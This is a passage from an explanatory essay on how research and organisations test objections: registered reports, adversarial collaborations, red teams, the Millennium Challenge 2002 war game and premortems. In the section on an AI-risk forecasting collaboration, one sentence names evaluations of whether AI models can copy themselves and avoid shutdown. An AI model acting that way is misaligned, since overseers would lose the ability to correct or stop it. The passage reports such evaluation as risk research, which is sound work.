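Chambers and Tzavella report a smaller comparison, in which other people could get the same numbers from the same data for 57% of 35 psychology registered reports with open data and code, compared with 31% of ordinary articles in an earlier analysis. Stricter data-sharing rules at the journals that offer registered reports could explain part of the difference.

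A randomised trial would settle more than any of these comparisons, and Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, asked for funding to run one. The most recent overview is a scoping review, a survey of what research exists on a subject, that a team presented in June 2026 at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS). Its summary, SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), calls the evidence limited. It lists better reporting of negative results, more openness about methods and data, and higher study quality as potential benefits. It also finds a particular need for research on how authors write these reports and how reviewers handle them, which matters because the value of a promise to publish depends on the quality of the Stage 1 review.

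### The wait before the work

Stage 1 typically delays the start of research by several months. Someone on a short contract, or with a grant that requires data straight away, may not be able to wait. Authors rarely pass Stage 1 after one round of review. Of the 36 who told Registered Reports Community Feedback about Stage 1 at Peer Community in Registered Reports, five had one round and 16 had two. One had seven and another had eight.

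Whether registered reports take longer overall is less clear. An ordinary study can start at once, but its authors may then spend a long time submitting the paper to one journal after another, whereas in-principle acceptance settles where a registered report will appear. Syed and Frankenhuis say there are no good data on total time, partly because a fair comparison is hard to choose. Even if the totals were equal, the registered report's delay would be worse for a junior researcher because it comes before there is anything to show for the work.

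Medical researchers face a further delay because an ethics committee must also approve the exact plan. If the journal's reviewers ask for a change, the plan goes back to the committee, and if the committee wants another change, the plan returns to the journal. Chambers and Tzavella call this a tennis match. It happens because the journal and the committee must both approve the plan, and neither has to accept the other's decision.

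The format also suits some research poorly. When each experiment depends on the result of the last, researchers can't write the whole plan in advance. Authors may add exploratory analyses to a registered report, but when exploration is the main purpose, there is little for reviewers to approve. Syed and Frankenhuis accept this, but add that many researchers who call their work exploratory turn out to have definite expectations they could have tested.

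Uptake is low, which is not surprising given these drawbacks. By 2022, 295 journals offered registered reports, but only 81 had published a completed one. Soper, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz (2026), in *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale*, report that the large general journal *PLOS One* has published 62 registered report articles since 2020 and 2,726 study protocols since 2021. A study protocol also sets out planned research, but the journal does not promise to publish the results. Researchers are evidently willing to write up their plans for a journal, but they published about 44 times as many study protocols as registered report articles, probably in part because they did not want to hold up a study while reviewers debated its design.

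Meghreblian (2023), in *Registered Reports Community Feedback*, lists some reasons colleagues give for avoiding the format: they have never written a registered report, someone more senior decides how the team works, or they cannot spare the time at the start. Junior researchers do use the format, however. PhD students and postdocs were first authors of 77% of the 141 Stage 1 submissions that Chambers and Tzavella examined at four journals.

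### Ways to shorten it

Much of the delay is spent waiting for reviewers to become available. Peer Community in Registered Reports therefore offers scheduled review. Authors first send a short outline, and the editor uses it to book reviewers for a fixed date, perhaps six weeks away, while the authors write the full plan. Chambers and Tzavella estimate that this could cut the first round of review from weeks or months to days, although later rounds would take as long as before. The service also accepts programmatic reports, in which one approved plan leads to several papers, so the authors go through Stage 1 only once.

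During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Royal Society Open Science* sped up its review of study plans. Nearly 900 scientists joined a network whose members would review a plan within 24 to 48 hours of agreeing to, and the journal aimed to finish the first round in seven days. It had published six completed reports from the scheme by the time Chambers and Tzavella wrote. This shows that fast review is possible in an emergency, when people will drop other work for it. At least 13 journals avoid the wait altogether through results-blind review, where authors finish the study but hide the results from reviewers until the journal has decided whether to accept it. The results can't influence that decision, but it comes too late for reviewers to improve the design, and authors can still shape their analysis to suit the data.

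Funders already review research plans before paying for them, so a funder and a journal could share one review. Clark, Drax and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Registered Reports Funding Partnerships*, interviewed 32 people involved in six such partnerships, which varied in how closely the funder and journal worked together. The Children's Tumor Foundation passed its successful applications to *PLOS One* along with the reviews it had collected. Cancer Research UK reviewed grant applications as usual and invited applicants to submit a separate plan to a journal, which also reviewed it as usual, so this arrangement saved little duplicated work. Most funders and editors were satisfied, but only one author had reached publication by the time of the interviews. Clark and colleagues concluded that a randomised trial was possible in principle, but that the partnerships handled too few submissions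 to support one.

Users of Peer Community in Registered Reports rate it 4.8 out of 5 for speed and 4.6 for quality on Registered Reports Community Feedback. Of 34 authors who answered a question about how much power reviewers had over their designs, 30 thought it about right and two thought it too much. These responses should be heavily discounted because nearly all the authors had won in-principle acceptance, so people whose plans failed are almost absent, and 17 of the 20 Stage 1 reviewers who responded were or had been on the service's staff. The ratings also measure satisfaction, which depends on expectations, so someone who expected to wait six months may rate a three-month wait highly.

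### Trials in computing

Software engineering researchers began testing the format in 2020 at a conference on mining software repositories, the stored histories of programming projects. Conference reviewers handle Stage 1, and the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* handles Stage 2. Ernst and Baldassarre (2023), in *Registered reports in software engineering*, give results from three conferences up to late 2022. In the five conference rounds with full counts, 21 of 57 submitted plans received in-principle acceptance. Two further rounds brought acceptances to 31. The accepted plans had led to 16 Stage 2 submissions and six published papers, with other studies still under way.

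Ernst and Baldassarre also surveyed the first round's authors and reviewers and received 25 responses. All the participants said they would submit again, but six were not comfortable with a Stage 1 acceptance leading to a journal paper. One reviewer felt "a bit uncomfortable to have this burden on my shoulders" so early in the process. The worry is reasonable, because reviewers have only one chance to object to the method.

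Exploratory work caused the most trouble. In a typical data-mining study, researchers test several algorithms on a set of software records to see which does best, without predicting the winner. Reviewers found it hard to promise publication for a result that might turn out to be trivial. The conferences responded with "continuity acceptance", which gives authors comments on the plan and permission to continue. Authors then face another in-depth review once the results are in, so they lose the protection against reopened arguments.

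Even the full format seems to settle arguments less firmly here than in psychology. Ernst and Baldassarre write in one place that Stage 2 papers usually needed only minor revisions at first, and in another that they nearly always needed major ones. When researchers departed from a plan and reviewers did not accept the reasons, the paper went back to ordinary full review. The promise can also be uncertain. ICSME's *Call for Registrations*, which invited plans for a 2026 software maintenance conference, said the agreement with the journal was still being finalised.

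Massacci and Mbaka (2026), in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, want to go much further. They complain that registered reports remain outside the main conference programme and sometimes outside the published proceedings. Under their proposal, conferences would accept plans one year and results the next, and anyone could carry out an approved plan, including rivals of the people who wrote it. The chair would dismiss any reviewer who tried to reopen the approved method. If several teams tested the same plan, a single group's mistakes would be more likely to be noticed, although researchers may be reluctant to publish a good plan that a faster team could carry out first.

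Machine learning has tried this on a smaller scale. A 2020 NeurIPS workshop, *The pre-registration experiment*, reviewed experimental plans before the results existed. Its organisers argued that the field rewards researchers for beating the best score on a benchmark, while negative results go unreported and other groups waste time repeating them. The proceedings contain 23 papers, which shows that researchers can write such plans for machine learning, but without a comparison group the workshop cannot show that early review improved the work. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) made a similar case for registered reports in research on language processing.

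Some machine learning researchers now register their plans without a journal or a reviewer. For *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), a study of ways to shrink language models, the researchers committed their plans to a public repository before each pilot experiment. The project also had a small program meant to act as an automatic gate, but the researchers later discovered that the project had never loaded it, and they found no evidence that it had ever run.

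## Turning an objection into an agreed test

Registered reports settle objections to a plan, but many doubts arise only after a study is finished. A reviewer reads the results and suspects another explanation, or two laboratories publish opposite findings and criticise each other for years. One rule for such cases is that critics should name an observation that would settle their objection. For example, a critic who doubts that naps improve memory could predict that people who rest awake will remember just as many words as people who nap. Unlike the doubt alone, this prediction gives the researchers an experiment to run, and it commits the critic to giving way if the nappers remember more.

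Both sides also have to agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Suppose the critic suspects that volunteers try harder after a nap because they expect it to help. Better scores in the nap group would not rule this out, and the critic should say so while the team can still change the design.

### Registered revisions

In ordinary peer review, authors who receive a request for more data do the work first and learn the journal's decision afterwards, which brings back the problems that registered reports avoid. Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* describes a policy that puts the decision first:

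1. A reviewer asks for new data or a new analysis.
2. The authors write a plan for the extra work instead of starting on it.
3. If the journal approves the plan, it grants in-principle acceptance, the same promise it would make for a registered report.
4. The authors carry out the plan and report what they find.

The authors test what the reviewer doubts, and publication no longer depends on the result. The policy cannot correct selective reporting in the original study, because the authors finished that study before anyone approved a plan. But they avoid the long wait that a registered report imposes before research can begin.

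The Center is testing the policy through randomised trials at journals. A manuscript becomes eligible when a reviewer requests new data or analyses, and the Center then randomly assigns it to a registered revision or the usual review. Each journal runs its own trial on a shared protocol and keeps control of its editorial decisions, and the Center plans to pool the results. The main outcome is the time from submission to final decision. The policy could lengthen or shorten that time, since approving a plan adds a step but the promise may remove later rounds of review. The trials also track how many manuscripts reach a decision, how often authors report null results, and what authors and editors think of the process. The listed outcomes do not include whether the extra work answered the reviewer's doubt.

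So far there is only a pilot. By May 31, 2025, 141 authors at seven journals had agreed to take part, the Center had randomised 24 manuscripts, and five had reached a final decision. Editors were broadly positive, and the Center has invited more journals to join. It has not published a comparison of the two groups, and five decisions would be far too few to compare them.

### Opponents who share an experiment

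In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, often with a neutral arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) sets out a procedure. The opponents agree on a first study and try to identify results that would change their minds, at least partly. They also say how they would interpret results that went against them, and the arbiter writes down their answers so that nobody can misremember them. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating. After the first study, each side may propose one more experiment, because people who dislike a result usually find a way to explain it away. Everyone then writes a single article by an agreed deadline, with separate discussions where they still disagree.

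The three psychologists presented this as a new method. Four months later, in an *Erratum* (2001), they acknowledged that Edwin Locke had arbitrated a similar collaboration between two opponents years before.

Their own dispute was about a famous error. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and asked people to judge the probability of various statements about her. Most rated "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman argued that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" had misled them, at least when the question asked how many women like Linda fitted each description. "Friends and colleagues" usually means everyone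 in either group, so some people might have read "bank tellers and feminists" the same way.

Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which rules out that reading, and predicted that the error would disappear. Kahneman accepted the wording and predicted that the error would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. Some participants also judged unrelated "filler" descriptions.

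| Experiment | People per group (average) | Filler items | "Bank tellers" | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, designed jointly | 108 | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig | 96 | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman | 40 | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

In the first experiment, the error appeared with "and are", as Kahneman had predicted. But it also appeared with "bank tellers who are feminists", where both men had expected it to vanish, and it did not appear in a parallel story about a man called James. In the second experiment, the error disappeared with "and are". Hertwig had predicted this, but Kahneman called it a complete surprise. The error returned in the third experiment.

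Neither man gave up his theory. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that judging a description on its own could prevent it. They agreed that filler items mattered because the items led people to compare descriptions, which nobody had predicted. They still disagreed about what went on in people's minds during the comparison. Mellers and colleagues argue that such a collaboration should be judged by whether it produces surprising results and new testable ideas, and by that standard theirs did well.

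Later evidence favoured Kahneman on the original question. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. As before, they found the error with Linda but not with James, and they found no support for Hertwig's explanation. The entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed.

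### Income and happiness

Kahneman later joined a collaboration that did end in agreement. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton used more than 450,000 answers to a daily Gallup survey to argue that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had asked 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, found that average happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000.

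In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) looked for both patterns in Killingsworth's data. They predicted that happiness would level off only among unhappy people, starting at an income of about $100,000 after adjusting for inflation and for the income bands in the data. Happiness did level off there, but only in the least happy 15 to 20% of people. In the middle of the range, happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income. Among the happiest people, it rose faster above $100,000, which neither side had expected.

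Both original papers had therefore missed part of the pattern. Gallup's yes-or-no questions could identify unhappy people, but most people with high incomes had nearly perfect scores, so the scores did not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had studied only averages, in which the different patterns partly cancelled out.

This case was unusually easy because the data already existed, the opponents accepted each other's findings as valid, and they agreed that Killingsworth's measure was the better one. The test was also looser than the one about Linda, because the opponents reanalysed one side's data and worked through many versions before settling on the details. Killingsworth and colleagues admit they were lucky to find such a close match, and they note that Deaton did not take part and should not be assumed to endorse the conclusion. The effect is also small,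 with median happiness at $250,000 only about five points higher on a 100-point scale than at $15,000.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium took on a much larger dispute. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, and its supporters place this network mainly towards the back of the brain. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the plan for testing the two theories against each other in *An adversarial collaboration protocol*, and the theories' leading proponents, Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi, are among its co-authors.

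*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded blood flow in the brains of 120 of them and magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data, using pass and fail criteria that supporters of both theories had accepted in advance.

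Each theory failed an important prediction. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. Many prefrontal electrodes responded to the appearance, but none of the 655 showed both bursts. The method could detect such pairs, because it found them at ten electrodes elsewhere. Integrated information theory predicted that certain areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised as long as the picture was visible, but the synchrony was brief. This failure is less certain, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered. The theory passed its test on duration, since some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture.

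Both camps found reasons to keep their theories. In the discussion published with the results, supporters of integrated information theory counted two of their three predictions as confirmed and suggested that sparse electrodes could explain why the third was not. The workspace side's reply, *GNW theoretical framework*, stresses the response when a picture appears. It adds that a study with only clearly visible pictures could not test the theory's central claims, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. That limitation is real, but the theory's champions could have seen it when they endorsed the design.

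The New York Times (2025) reports that 124 outside researchers also objected, signing an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiment had not tested its fundamental claims. Ferrante and colleagues concede part of this. The mathematical core of each theory is hard to test directly, so they tested claims about where and when the brain produces consciousness, and a theorist can change those claims and keep the core. They declined to declare either theory the winner.

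The project took seven years. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test in monkeys and mice. Its authors include proponents of both theories, so the project's participants evidently still think the method is worthwhile.

### A dispute about AI risk

Agreeing on a test is harder when the disputed event is decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The 11 worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism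 movement.

Over eight weeks they looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the obstacle to agreement.

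One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Even so, the organisers calculated that one of their top questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. A result that would shift one group's views often would not shift the other's. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations of danger. The worried group relied more on such arguments, and its most informative questions were mostly about progress in alignment research.

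Most of the questions are still open, but the Institute has checked some forecasts from a larger tournament it ran in 2022. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than specialists. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 at 2.3%. But across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The near-term results could therefore show who had misjudged the pace of AI, but not whose estimate for 2100 deserved more trust.

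### Objections without a test

Some sound objections have no practical test. The only full test of whether a spacecraft will kill its crew is to fly it. Even when an easier test exists, critics may lack the power to run it, as the *Columbia* engineers did when they wanted photographs of the wing. A strict rule that critics must name a test and carry it out would have silenced those engineers. It would also favour whatever is easy to measure, as the consciousness experiment partly did.

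A decision owner can still act on an untested objection by comparing the expected losses from going ahead and from stopping. Let p be the probability that the objection is right, H the harm of going ahead if it is, and L the loss from stopping if it is not. Stopping is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)L. If p is 5% and H is 100 times L, the project should stop, because the expected loss is 5L from going ahead and 0.95L from stopping. A perfect test would then be worth up to 0.95L. If H and L are equal, the expected loss from going ahead is only 0.05L, so a separate test is worth at most 0.05L. When the objection is to a cheap, reversible experiment, running the experiment is usually the sensible way to test it.

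The numbers will often be guesses, and critics can exaggerate H just as authors can play down p. But the comparison at least moves the argument from whether the critic has proof to how bad each mistake would be. Some objections need no new observation. If a critic says that a conclusion does not follow from its premises, someone can check the reasoning.

Another complaint is that the rule shifts work onto critics, who are often unpaid and have less access to the data than the authors do. Registered revisions largely avoid this, because the reviewer states the doubt and the authors design and carry out the work. Naming an informative observation can still be hard. The sceptics in the AI project spent a median of 80 hours on this and related tasks, and found nothing that would close most of the gap. So it seems fair to ask critics to try to name a test, but not to discard an objection because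 they can't.

Software may reduce the work of agreeing on a test. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to organise two camps' claims and to draft experiments about how people estimate the share of minority faces in a display. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two preregistered experiments, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The researchers did not compare this method with a collaboration without the models, so it is unknown how much they helped.

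The complaint with the most evidence is that losers reinterpret results. Hertwig and Kahneman both did so, as did both camps in the consciousness dispute. Written predictions cannot prevent this, but they let readers see which explanations came afterwards. A late explanation may be legitimate, because a test can fail through bad measurement as well as a bad theory. A useful check is whether the new explanation predicts anything. Kahneman's predicted that the error should return in Hertwig's version of the experiment if people were mentally distracted, which anyone could test.

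### When nobody changes their mind

Ideal reasoners may still disagree after a good test. Suppose an author is 90% sure that a method works and a critic is 30% sure. They agree that a working method would pass a certain test 90% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time. If the method passes, the author should become 98% sure and the critic 66%, which narrows the gap between them from 60 points to 32. If it fails, they should drop to 53% and 5%, which leaves a gap of 48 points, and the author would still think the method slightly more likely to work than not.

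A decision owner who began at 50%, however, should move to 82% after a pass or 11% after a failure. That shift is enough to settle many decisions, even if the author and critic still disagree. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a similar point about the consciousness experiment in The New York Times, saying the best hope was that "other people may change their minds".

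## Murder boards, red teams and premortems

An agreed test can take years, and some plans get only one attempt. An army cannot try two invasion plans and compare the results, and a nominee for high office usually gets one confirmation hearing. Organisations therefore arrange for criticism before they commit. In a murder board, colleagues question a presenter harshly before the real audience can. A red team attacks a plan or system as an opponent would. In a premortem, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, planners assume that their plan has failed and list possible causes.

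| | Murder board | Red team | Premortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Colleagues playing the hostile audience | People who did not make the plan | The planners |
| What they receive | A draft briefing or proposal, or a nominee's record | The plan, a set question and access to evidence | The plan |
| How long it runs | Hours, sometimes repeated over days | Hours for one exercise, longer for a whole project | About half an hour to several hours |
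| What they hand over | Hard questions and spoken criticism | A report, a briefing or both | A list of causes of failure |
| Who must respond | The presenter | The sponsor who asked for the review | The plan's owner |

Before a US Senate confirmation hearing, White House staff and lawyers rehearse with the nominee by playing the senators. They study the nominee's record, ask the most hostile questions they can think of, and afterwards tell the nominee which answers failed. Military officers rehearse important briefings in the same way. Companies bidding for government contracts usually call their version a red team review, in which employees who did not write the proposal score it as the customer would.

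A murder board can hardly stall a project, because it has no say in the real decision and must finish before the hearing or briefing. Its weakness is that it trains the presenter as well as testing the plan. If the presenter learns to talk smoothly about a flaw without fixing it, the flawed plan is more likely to be approved.

### How a red team works

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), a sponsor writes the question, sets the limits of the work and gives the red team any authority it needs. The ministry recommends four to eight members, ideally six, because smaller teams lack variety and larger ones are hard to run. Some members should be experts on the subject and others good analysts who do not know it, which makes the team less likely to share one blind spot.

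In argument mapping, one of the handbook's techniques, the team writes each assumption, factual statement, deduction and conclusion on a separate slip of paper. It works backwards from the main conclusion, linking each slip to whatever supports it, and marks in red every place where the support fails. The planners then know which steps to repair, which is far more useful than hearing that the plan is unconvincing.

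The team reports its findings to the sponsor, who should be ready to act on them. The planners usually see the findings too. Like NASA's review boards, the team gives advice but doesn't make the decisions.

The ministry distinguishes a red team from a red cell, which plays a particular adversary. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written by a committee that advises the US defence secretary, uses "red team" for both, and also for senior outsiders who offer independent judgement. The distinction matters because a red team can point to any flaw, while a red cell has to stay in character, so people who dislike its move can object that the real enemy would never make it.

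The US Army ran its own red-team school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, until 2021. That year, Britain's defence ministry shifted its advice from formal teams towards quick techniques that planners can use themselves, because separate teams take time and people that many projects cannot spare. But planners who use these techniques on their own lose the criticism of an outsider with no stake in the plan.

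### Millennium Challenge 2002

A red cell in a war game is in a difficult position because the organisation that writes the rules may also want a particular result. Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002, which cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 service members at live training sites and in linked computer simulations. US Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the country's largest joint experiment. The exercise was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly through better information and closely coordinated attacks.

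*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the war game from interviews with most of the senior officials. A US "Blue" team of 350, led by Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, faced a "Red" team of 90, led by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. Red played a hostile power in the Persian Gulf in a scenario set in 2007. A control group under another retired general, Gary Luck, ran the game and judged the results of each move.

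Van Riper already distrusted such games. In a game the year before, controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that the game supported its concepts. When Van Riper complained, he was promised an honest contest next time. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command and had chosen him for the role, said publicly that Red could win.

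Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack to follow, so he struck first. Red fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rushed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Blue's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes.

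Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise a landing that depended on that fleet, so Kernan had the controllers refloat the ships. Afterwards, the controllers forbade Red to fire on the aircraft carrying Blue's troops and ordered it to place its air defences in the open. They also began sending orders to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to him. Six days into the game, he stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser. Blue then achieved most of its objectives.

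Van Riper set out his complaints in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He listed the constraints on Red, usually with the controllers' reasons, and rated how much each would distort an assessment of the concepts.

| Constraint on Red | Reason the controllers gave | Van Riper's grade |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on Blue's forces as they deployed before the game | Blue could not adjust its orders in that period | Moderate |
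| No major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few staff to run the game around the clock | Significant |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander | Significant |
| Controllers directed Red's forces from July 29 | Blue was not ready to land, and the simulation had to match live events | Very significant |
| Red's troops surrendered two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to take all four | Moderate alone, very significant with similar scripting |

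Some orders did more than limit Red's choices. One message told Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". When Blue could not find Red's commander in the simulation, controllers scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him.

### The dispute over the constraints

Kernan gave his side at a Pentagon briefing, transcribed in the US Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise and did not know all the practical limits. The transport aircraft, for example, were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere, but the troops in the experiment could do neither.

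He also disputed what the sinking of the fleet proved. The live ships had to use fixed training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved their virtual counterparts to the same positions. So Blue's fleet appeared within sight of the shore, although the navy would normally have kept it over the horizon. Controllers had also switched off the ships' self-defence systems in the model, because the systems kept attacking civilian traffic.

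These are good reasons not to treat the ten-minute defeat as a forecast of a real battle, but they probably do not fully explain the defeat. Van Riper reports that a retired naval officer reassessed the losses after learning that the model had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. Removing every hit from such missiles saved only one ship. But that correction did not account for the fleet's position, and nobody reran the battle with the ships farther out.

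Blue had artificial advantages too. It fired 117 ship-launched interceptors at Red's ballistic missiles, but the navy would have owned only 50, even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

Refloating the fleet was defensible in itself, because repeating a failed attempt can show whether people have learned from it, and Blue did fend off Red's later attacks. But the scripted events that followed could not count as evidence, because the controllers had chosen their outcomes. The command admitted in its final report, as quoted by Zenko, that Red's freedom shrank until "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory. The Defense Science Board called the exercise more a demonstration than an experiment.

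Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. Despite Blue's victory, he said only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. He also regretted having used the words "free play". The game was meant both to find out whether the concepts worked and to complete a landing on schedule, and these purposes conflicted as soon as Red won. Trying concepts in simulation, which Kernan preferred for future experiments, would have separated the two purposes, because a failed run there does little harm and staff can repeat it.

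Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders and received no response. An email he sent to colleagues reached the press and made the dispute public, but the report stayed secret. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a researcher requested it in 2013, and releasing part of it took eleven years and reviews by five agencies. But Bell told Zenko that everyone had learned from his defeat, and he estimated that he later set up at least 20 red teams.

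### Premortems and the 30% claim

A team can run a premortem without outsiders. In Klein's version, the leader tells team members, who already know the plan, to imagine that it has failed disastrously. They spend a few minutes writing down possible reasons, then take turns reading out one at a time until every reason is listed. Afterwards, the plan's owner reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. People who would hesitate to call a colleague's plan bad can speak freely, because the leader has told them to assume it failed.

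The UK Ministry of Defence adds a search for root causes. After defining what failure would look like, the team asks what would have produced each immediate cause, then asks the same of each answer until it reaches an action or decision in the plan, which the planners can change. Suppose the team imagines a product launch failing because customers cannot log in. The login system collapsed under the load because nobody had tested it at that scale, and the plan had cut a week of testing to save money, so the team can restore that week.

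*Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, found that people explained an outcome more fully when they treated it as certain. Whether the event lay in the past or the future made little difference by itself. The study did not check the explanations against what later happened, so it does not support advocates' frequent claim that premortems make people 30% better at identifying why a project will fail. Klein made a similar claim in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, citing the paper. The finding about certainty gives some support to telling a team that its plan has definitely failed, but a longer list of reasons may simply contain more wrong ones.

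Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran a more direct test in 2010. They had 178 people evaluate a plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic, using a premortem or one of several other methods. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique, a list of pros and cons, or a list of cons alone. This is useful if planners are too confident, as they often are. The builders of the Sydney Opera House expected it to take four years and cost A$7 million, but it took 14 years and cost A$102 million. But the experiment measured confidence, and a method that lowered confidence equally in all plans would stop good ones as well as bad ones. A stronger test would give teams a mix of sound plans and plans with known flaws, and count how often the teams using each method told them apart.

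### Assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists have done more experiments on the devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against a plan. They often compare this role with dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates the two. The control group usually gets an expert's recommendation with no organised challenge.

Charles Schwenk combined the results of such experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise his work as showing that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that earlier research had found both techniques better than the expert approach. If the two are about equally effective, devil's advocacy is the easier choice because nobody has to construct a second plan.

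*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, compared groups in which one person really held a minority view with groups in which someone was assigned to argue for one. Sincere dissent stimulated more original thought than any of the three versions of the assigned role they tested. Listeners may discount objections from someone who has been told to object, and an assigned critic may give up more easily.

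In a related experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, which De Dreu and Weingart also cite, teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion began. A sponsor should therefore look first for a capable person who already doubts the plan, and assign a devil's advocate if there isn't one. Van Riper was a sincere critic of this sort, but he also wanted to discredit the concepts he was testing, which gave his opponents a reason to discount his verdict.

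Most of this evidence comes from laboratory groups whose members had no careers or budgets at stake. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of teams and found that teams that disagreed more about their work generally performed worse. Struggling teams may argue more, so the result does not prove that disagreement hurt performance. But it does suggest that the benefits seen in the laboratory depend on keeping the argument short and impersonal.

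### Ignored, captured or used for show

The Defense Science Board describes good red-team work that had little visible effect. For about ten years, the US missile defence programme asked small groups of young officers and civilians to solve a countermeasure problem without any secret information about the defences. The participants had recent engineering degrees and used commercial electronics and ordinary machine tools. They often built working devices, several of which flew in tests. After more than a dozen of these projects, the board could not tell whether they had much influenced the programme. The engineers had shown what an unsophisticated enemy could do, but apparently nobody had to respond to their findings.

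Capture is harder to notice, because a captured team still produces reports. Its members may depend on the people they criticise, or try to guess what the sponsor wants to hear. The board recommends protection from senior management and enough contact with the planners to understand their work. These aims conflict, because a team misunderstands the plan if it is too distant from the planners and starts to defend it if it is too close. Board members added that they had rarely received a clear objective when serving on red teams themselves.

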